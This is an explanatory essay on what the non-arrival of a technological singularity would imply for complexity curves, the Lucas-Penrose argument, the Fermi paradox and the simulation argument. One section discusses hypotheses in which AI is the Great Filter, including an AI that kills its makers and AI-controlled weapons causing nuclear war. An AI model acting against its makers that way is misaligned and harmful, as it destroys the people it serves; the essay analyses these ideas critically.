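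At the start, both files are small because "cream above coffee" describes the whole picture. At the end, the unblurred picture of a 100-by-100 grid needs about 10,000 bits, one for each cell, because no pattern remains that could shorten the description. The blurred picture is an even brown by then, so its file is small again. That file is largest in between, when irregular tendrils of cream reach into the coffee.

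The tendrils seem to form only if particles get in one another's way. In a second version, cream particles could share a cell and move independently. Random flickers along the borders between the three groups made complexity appear to rise there too. This apparent rise almost disappeared when the researchers used seven groups and smoothed out the flickers, and they proved that complexity must stay low in this version. In the original version, the rise remained after the same correction, but they could not prove that it was real because the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity.

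### Complexity as the rate of change of entropy

Modis turned the coffee example into a formula. If S is entropy and C is complexity, then

C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when entropy is rising fastest. Modis applied this to the universe, which began as a smooth, hot plasma and will probably end with its particles spread evenly through space. Both states are simple to describe, so he expected the greatest complexity around the middle.

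But Aaronson and colleagues measured the complexity of the blurred picture rather than the rate at which entropy rises, and the two can peak at different times. In unstirred coffee, the mixed layer widens with the square root of time, and entropy grows with it. Entropy therefore gains as much in the first minute as in the next three, or in the five after that. It rises fastest at the beginning, when the picture is simplest. Stirring would change this, because it folds the liquids together, so mixing speeds up before it slows down. Modis described a stirred cup, but the simulation did not include stirring.

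Black holes are a harder case for the formula. Physicists estimate that giant black holes hold nearly all the entropy in the observable universe. When one of them swallows a star, entropy rises enormously, so the formula would make this one of the most complex events in the universe. Yet physicists can describe the black hole afterwards using only its mass, spin and electric charge.

Modis also gives the example of a die thrown for centuries. As its corners wear down, it can also come to rest on a rounded corner, so the result is harder to predict. Eventually it becomes a sphere and lands the same way every time. A throw of the new die provides log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits of information. With seven equally likely results it would provide 2.81 bits, and the sphere provides none. If "entropy" means the total information from all throws so far, the information in each throw is the entropy's rate of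 change, and the formula is true by definition. But the entropy of coffee describes its present state, not a running total, so the die can't show that the formula works for coffee or for the universe. In 2026 Modis conceded that the formula "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases".

### Is the universe half over?

Modis fitted a logistic curve to his 28 milestones and concluded in 2012 that the total amount of change in the universe is finite and that change peaked in the mid-1990s. He wrote that people born in the 1940s could witness three milestones in a lifetime of 80 years, which nobody had done before or would do again. He called this "the world's prime". He also inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe would end in roughly another 15 billion years.

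This inference is easy to misread because his curve measures time in milestones, not years. The gaps between milestones shrank from billions of years to decades, and he expects them to lengthen again in reverse order. After about 27 more milestones, the universe would be twice as old as it is now.

All of Modis's data come from the rising side of the curve, so they can't show what the falling side will look like. The symmetry comes from the equation he chose. Other S-curves are lopsided. The Gompertz curve, for example, which biologists use to model tumour growth, is steepest at 37% of its ceiling. Modis acknowledged that the true pattern might not be exactly symmetrical, but said the coffee study had found a symmetrical bell. In that study, Aaronson and colleagues reported a rise and a fall, but did not claim that one mirrored the other.

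The time left also depends on where the list begins. The table applies the same reasoning to three starting points from Modis's own lists.

| First milestone | Modis's date for it | Time left, by symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Bang | 15.5 billion years ago | 15.5 billion years |
| The solar system and life on Earth | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years |
| The control of fire | 700,000 years ago | 700,000 years |

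Modis considered the second starting point himself and saw rough confirmation in the Sun, which is 4.6 billion years old and has about 5.5 billion years left. But any list of milestones that peaks now will give a future as long as its past, so the match shows only that the Sun is about halfway through its life, which astronomers already knew.

Of the 28 milestones, 26 happened on Earth. Modis acknowledged that he was describing an "anthropic" universe, one seen from a human point of view. He appealed to the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the laws of physics depend on the existence of consciousness. Even if Wheeler was right, there may be conscious beings elsewhere with different histories. If an asteroid destroyed the Earth tomorrow, Modis's list would end, but the other hundred billion or more stars in the Milky Way would be unaffected.

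Modis's own formula makes the Earth even less important. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so people contribute almost nothing to the growth of entropy. If complexity were the rate of that growth, no invention could noticeably move the universe's peak in complexity.

Cosmologists' direct evidence about the universe's future doesn't support a date 15 billion years away. Aaronson and colleagues put the final, evenly mixed state about 10^100 years in the future. The smallest stars can shine for trillions of years, and new ones may keep forming for about 100 trillion. On that estimate, the universe is about 0.01% of the way through the age of stars. Star formation has already peaked, and is now about a tenth as fast as it was ten billion years ago, but that peak came before the Sun existed and has nothing to do with the internet or AI.

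The coffee cup is also a poor model of the Earth because the cup is a closed system. Sunlight brings the Earth about ten thousand times as much energy as people use, and the planet sheds the waste heat into space. Complexity could therefore keep growing here for a very long time while the universe as a whole runs down.

### Chaisson's energy flows

Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, measured complexity without choosing milestones. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, calculated how much energy flows through each kilogram of a system every second:

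energy rate density = power / mass

A person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or roughly 2 watts per kilogram for a body mass of 70 kilograms. The Sun produces far more power in total, but it is so massive that its power per kilogram is about ten thousand times lower.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Human society, per kilogram of people | 50 |
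| Car | 100 |
| F-15 fighter aircraft | 6,100 |

Systems that appeared later in cosmic history generally have higher values, and the rise has become steeper. This is better evidence of acceleration than the milestones, because power and mass are measured in standard units, so anyone can check the figures.

It is less clear that the numbers measure complexity. In a comment printed with the chapter, Modis called the measure the best attempt he had seen, but objected that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times more complex than playing the violin. (Chaisson's figures make it four times.) Modis also complained that the measure makes a jet engine a thousand times more complex than a mammal. By the same measure, a candle would be about a hundred times more complex than a brain, since a 50-gram candle gives off about 80 watts, or 1,600 watts per kilogram.

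The measure's main weakness for AI is that it penalises efficiency. Chaisson gave 32 watts per kilogram for the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, and 28 for a modern laptop of similar ability weighing about two kilograms. If better software made the same machine ten times as capable on the same power, its score would not change. An intelligence explosion driven by software could therefore happen without showing up in Chaisson's graph.

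Chaisson used "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the first stars, the origin of life, the first many-celled creatures and the birth of language. He thought a technological singularity was near but no more fundamental than these. If he was right about the past, the earlier transitions would still have happened even if the technological singularity never arrived, and the sequence would only lack the milestone he expected next. He also thought it seemed inevitable that something would replace humanity as the most complex system known. That is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can predict evolution, and a long series of past transitions doesn't guarantee another.

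He usefully distinguished slower growth from decline. Energy flow in many systems rises quickly and then levels off, but he found no noticeable fall in systems that survived, though by his account most collapsed. Some colleagues had interpreted the levelling-off as a loss of complexity, when only its growth had slowed.

Modis's argument has the same problem. His formula divides a milestone's importance by the years until the next one, and he calls the result the "increase in complexity". If the increases shrink from 10 to 8 to 5, complexity is still growing. Suppose instead that the result is the level of complexity, C. Then C = dS/dt means that the entropy added before the next milestone is

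C × years until the next milestone = importance

Modis assumes that every milestone is equally important, so entropy would rise by the same amount each time and never follow an S-curve. He gets his S-curve by adding up the values of C without multiplying them by the years. Neither reading of the milestones shows that complexity is about to fall.

### What a levelling-off on Earth would show

If progress on Earth levelled off for good, it would refute Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is "the inevitable next step in the evolutionary process". We could infer much less about other planets, and how much would depend on the cause. A war or a ban would affect only Earth. A limit on intelligence that followed from the laws of physics would apply everywhere, but it would only restrict how clever the minds in Kurzweil's sixth epoch could be, not stop them from spreading.

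People would also have to wait a very long time before they could call a plateau permanent. In Modis's list, three billion years separate the origin of life from the first multicellular organisms. A visitor to Earth halfway through that period could reasonably have concluded that life would never get beyond single cells.

A peak at the present day is suspicious for another reason. Modis's universe lasts about 31 billion years, so if all dates are equally likely, the chance that its peak would fall in any particular 80-year lifetime is about one in 400 million. Living near a peak of human invention isn't very surprising, because about 7% of all the people ever born are alive now, and more people can invent more things. But this explains only why people might find a peak in their own history, and inhabitants of another planet could find one in theirs billions of years earlier or later.

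Modis's latest paper also points to a local cause. He found that his complexity curve lags the yearly growth of world population by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. If births drive the curve, it describes only humans, and a fall in births would not reduce complexity elsewhere in the universe.

Korotayev also found a turning point close to his own time, but he used some of the same milestones, so his result is not fully independent. Modis's 2025 revision moved his peak about twenty years later, which kept it close to the present. If someone repeats the exercise in 2050 and finds a peak in the 2040s, the peak's date probably depends on when the study is done.

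## What non-arrival would say about minds, the silent sky and simulated worlds

If the singularity never arrives, that alone would not show that the mind is more than a computer, that nobody else in the galaxy gets much further than we have, or that we do not live in a simulation. Each conclusion needs further premises, and none follows if the cause was local, such as a ban or a war on Earth.

### Is thought more than computation?

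An argument from failure to the nature of mind might go like this:

1. If thinking is computation, people can build a machine that thinks as well as they do.
2. If they can build one, sooner or later they will.
3. They never do.
4. So thinking is not computation.

The second premise is the weakest. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody had built one when he died in 1871, mostly because he lacked money and backers. His failure did not show that such machines were impossible, since engineers built general-purpose computers in the 1940s. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams would be the same sort of failure on a larger scale.

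Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that thinking is not computation. If it is computation, they see a 50% chance that war, law or bad software will still prevent human-level machines before 2100. If 2100 comes without such machines, their 10% estimate should rise only to about 18%. The estimate should rise much further if machines kept failing at one particular kind of thinking while money and chips were plentiful.

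The physicist Roger Penrose gave a reason to expect that kind of failure. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, had published an early version of the argument, and Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply without understanding them. For any consistent system F that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to this:

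G: F does not prove this sentence.

If F proved G, G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's later version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
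3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, although it should be able to prove anything I can work out on that assumption.
5. So F does not capture my reasoning, whichever system F is.

Penrose concluded that no computer program could reproduce a mathematician's understanding. He conjectured that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can imitate.

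Critics usually attack the second step. A mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. If F describes her own brain, it may be too long and tangled for her to check, much as nobody can check an AI model by reading its billions of numbers. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought the deepest flaw was the assumption that we know we are sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines. Good mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contradicted itself.

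Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Penrose. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he thought that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems nobody can ever solve. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, also argues that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine. Even Penrose, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), concluded only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" method, so they could still be using a sound method that nobody can know to be sound.

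AI helped solve famous problems in 2026, but this doesn't refute Penrose's argument, because a computer that searches every possible proof in a formal system will eventually find any proof that exists there. Still, if mathematical insight depended on something no computer can do, we would expect computers to do poorly on problems for which experts had long lacked the right idea. By Clark's account, computers have often supplied that idea.

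AI models also make mistakes, detect some of them and revise their answers. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so it has little bearing on a reasoner that sometimes contradicts itself, whether human or machine. Penrose's supporters would now need to find mathematical truths that people reliably recognise and machines reliably miss.

Even if Penrose were right, the singularity could still arrive. Good's machine has to design better machines, which doesn't obviously require it to recognise its own Gödel sentence. And if brains use some unknown physics, engineers might learn to use it too.

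### Where is everybody?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" He meant visitors from other planets. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes that Fermi only asked a question, and credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox, in 1975.

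In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star to a "colonization explosion", in which a civilisation spreads through its galaxy and beyond. Humanity is at the eighth. Hanson argued that since nobody seems to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable. He called whatever makes the path so hard the Great Filter. If the hard steps are behind us, we may have a great future, but the easier it was to get this far, the worse our chances of getting further. Finding that life had arisen independently on Mars would therefore be bad news.

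A short post titled *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* applied this to machines. Once a civilisation has AI, it could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before AI. The post concluded that either the filter lies in our past or AI is hard to build. The argument needs four premises:

1. Many civilisations have reached our stage.
2. A good share of them go on to have a singularity.
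3. The machines that result spread between the stars.
4. We would notice them.

If all four were true, the sky would not look empty, so at least one is false. Anyone who takes the silence as evidence that singularities don't happen has to defend the other three.

The first premise is much less secure than it looks. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of planets where life begins and the time a civilisation lasts. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how using a single best guess for each factor can mislead. In its simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars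 should have about 100 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10^44.

But nobody knows that every factor is 0.1. When the researchers drew each one at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few low factors are enough to make life extremely rare. Slate Star Codex compared this to a coin toss in which heads creates ten billion civilisations and tails creates none. The average is five billion, but an empty sky wouldn't be surprising because it has a 50% chance of occurring.

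With more realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, before taking the silence into account. Including it raised the estimate to between 53% and 99.6%. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy had a much larger effect than radio searches of nearby stars, which made little difference. They concluded that the hard step is probably the origin of life, and that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out. This depends on their view that the chance of life beginning on a suitable planet is uncertain by a factor of at least 10^200. They acknowledged that the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than a factor of ten million.

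### What silence and non-arrival say about each other

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, analysed the Great Filter with Bayes' rule and found that their conclusions depend critically on one's initial beliefs.

Suppose it is equally likely that other civilisations at our stage have been common in the galaxy or that there have been none. Suppose it is also equally likely that four out of five civilisations at our stage eventually have a singularity whose machines spread visibly or that none ever does. Assume for now that no civilisation spreads without a singularity.

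| Possibility | At the start | After a silent sky | After non-arrival on Earth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others common, singularities common | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Others common, no singularities | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| We are alone, singularities common | 25% | 33% | 9% |
| We are alone, no singularities | 25% | 33% | 45% |

The silence lowers the chance that singularities are common from 50% to 33%. If the singularity then fails to arrive on Earth, this chance falls to 9%, and the chance that other civilisations exist rises from 33% to 45%, because a failure here would give us a reason why they might exist without our seeing them. A singularity on Earth would show that singularities happen, and the empty sky would then mean that we are alone.

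The figures depend on the cause of the failure and on starting beliefs. If a ban stopped AI on Earth, and the ban was equally likely whether or not singularities are possible, the last two columns would be the same. For someone who was already 99% sure that we are alone, the silence should lower the chance that singularities are common only from 50% to 49.7%.

The example depends most on the assumption that only a singularity leads to colonisation. If ordinary civilisations also spread, given a few million years, the silence rules out both rows in which others are common and leaves the chance of singularities at its original 50%. Hanson's ninth step requires colonisation but not runaway intelligence. An empty sky is therefore evidence against singularities only to the extent that they make colonisation more likely.

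The post *SIA says AI is no big threat* draws a much stronger conclusion. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis is more likely if it implies more observers in our position. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations like ours if civilisations are common, and only ours if they are rare. The possibility of many civilisations and no singularities then starts with a thousand times the weight of the possibility that we are alone, and after accounting for the silent sky, the chance that singularities are common is only 0.1%. If SIA is right, the silence is excellent evidence against an intelligence explosion on Earth. But Bostrom objected that SIA would also make a philosopher almost certain that the universe is enormous before any astronomer had looked, which is a good reason not to rely on it here.

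There is also a selection effect. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) describes "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy. A young civilisation can arise only where the loud ones have not yet arrived, so it is likely to see an empty sky even if they are filling the universe elsewhere.

### Machines that kill, hide or turn inward

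The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is the filter. He argued that AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilisations face its dangers while they are still on one planet. He suggested that they typically last only 100 to 200 years after they start communicating by radio. On optimistic assumptions, a new civilisation appears in the galaxy about once a century, so only one or two would exist at any time.

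An AI that killed its makers would still exist, though, and its silence would need explaining too. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) makes this objection to any theory in which hostile machines explain the silence, and Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises it against Garrett. He acknowledged that machines would be especially well suited to interstellar travel. His theory works better in another of his scenarios, in which countries give AI control of their weapons and a nuclear war destroys people and machines alike. War would then prevent the singularity before any superintelligence existed. But this would have to happen almost everywhere because, as Sandberg and colleagues noted, even 99% of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to resolve the paradox.

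Garrett later offered a different explanation, in which advanced civilisations survive but become undetectable. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumed that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology is between two levels, K_min and K_max. If technology grows exponentially at rate α, the time it spends between them is

τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

Garrett assumed that K_max is a million times K_min, which is about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty times the doubling time. We could detect a civilisation for 2,000 years if its technology doubles every century, but for only 20 years if it doubles every year. If one new civilisation appears per century, we could detect about twenty at any time in the first case and an average of 0.2 in the second.

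On this model, we should expect silence if singularities are common, which is the reverse of the worked example. If no civilisation ever reached a singularity, the silence would be more puzzling, because a civilisation that levelled off while still using strong radio signals would remain detectable for as long as it lasted. But the model works better for radio than for large engineering projects. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) recommends searching for waste heat, which all machines give off, whatever their technology. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

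Advanced minds might also lose interest in the outside world. Universe Today describes the transcension hypothesis of the futurist John Smart, who argues that civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and eventually to black holes. If singularities never happen anywhere, there may be no such minds to turn inward, and Smart's hypothesis would lose its mechanism.

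Hanson had answered this kind of idea in 1998, writing that even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would want more matter and energy for better computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster. Smart's hypothesis also has to hold for every group within every civilisation, because a single group that preferred to expand could fill the galaxy. Smart predicts that radio signals from inhabited planets will disappear one by one as their civilisations turn inward, but astronomers would have to find such signals before they could test this.

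Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's similar proposal that rational AI would see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that spreading would still be a sensible way to preserve knowledge and life, and would take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. Such probes could be small and quiet enough for us to miss, which weakens the fourth premise. Ivliev nevertheless thinks that an old civilisation within reach would probably have left some trace nearby, and concludes that there probably was no such civilisation.

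*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as bacteria do. And if we are alone, we would see no machines even if they could become conscious, because nobody else has built any.

### A galaxy in which everybody levels off

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) makes the most direct link between non-arrival and the silent sky. Robin Corbet, an astrophysicist, proposes that every civilisation's technology levels off somewhere beyond ours, but without another leap as large as electricity. He thinks a singularity may not occur, or may change the virtual world much more than the physical one. The galaxy might then contain about 100,000 civilisations, none able or willing to enclose a star or run a powerful beacon for millions of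 years.

Corbet suggests that civilisations stop exploring because they fear what their probes might become and grow bored with finding others much like themselves. His explanation has the same problem as Smart's. Self-copying probes don't require a singularity, and if each of 100,000 civilisations had just a one in 10,000 chance of filling the galaxy with them, we would expect about ten to have done it. Fear and boredom could plausibly stop many civilisations, but it is much harder to believe they would stop all 100,000.

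Astronomers may be able to test his proposal fairly soon. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a planet like Earth from about 650 light years away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, roughly a dozen would be that close to us. If a thorough search found none, they would have to be rarer than he suggests or emit weaker radio signals than we do.

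### Are we in a simulation?

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage go on to acquire vast computing power.
2. Almost none of those that do acquire it run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument rests on counting. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that acquire the computing power, i the fraction of those that run such simulations, and n the average number that each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, then

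share of people who are simulated = p·i·n / (p·i·n + 1)

Suppose that 1% of civilisations get the computing power, 1% of those are interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. Then p·i·n is 100, and about 99% of all people are simulated. Bostrom reasoned that if we can't tell whether we are simulated, we should think it about 99% likely that we are. He thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three statements.

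The next table keeps i at 1% and n at a million, and changes only p.

| What happens | p | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No civilisation anywhere gets enough computing power | 0 | 0 |
| Earth falls short, but 1% of civilisations succeed | 1% | 99% |
| Half of all civilisations succeed, without any runaway in intelligence | 50% | 99.98% |

Non-arrival everywhere supports the first statement if it means that nobody ever gets the computing power. Civilisations could level off and survive for millions of years without it, although people often summarise the statement as a claim that they die out. In either case there would be no simulations for us to live in.

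Non-arrival on Earth alone would hardly affect the simulation argument, because a small fraction of other civilisations would be enough to produce most of the people who ever live. If we are already in a simulation, our failure to reach a singularity might reveal more about its design than about the world outside. Bostrom suggested that the owners of a simulation might switch it off when its inhabitants were about to run vast simulations of their own, because continuing it would take too much computing power. The silent sky might also be a result of the design, since the owners could have left it empty to save effort.

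A civilisation could also have enormous computing power without an intelligence explosion. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if they averaged 50 years each, their combined experience comes to five trillion years. A gigawatt of today's chips matches about 140,000 brains and would take some 36 million years to reproduce all that experience. With the same power, chips at Landauer's limit would take about 140 years. These figures leave out the computing needed to simulate the world around those people, but a commenter on *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter*, who works on simulation and computer graphics, notes that every practical simulation is an approximation. The simulators would need detail only where somebody was looking.

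In this world the singularity in Good's sense never happens, but Bostrom's first statement is false, so his second and third become more likely. The simulators would still need to know how to write a program that works like a brain. If the singularity never arrived because of the software failure Vinge described, all that computing power might produce no simulated people.

Bostrom also assumed that a computer could have conscious experiences if it ran the right program. If Penrose is right that understanding and consciousness depend on physics that no computer can imitate, the figures in a simulation might be convincing but not conscious, and so unable to wonder whether they were simulated. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle this, because a program could prove a theorem without experiencing anything.
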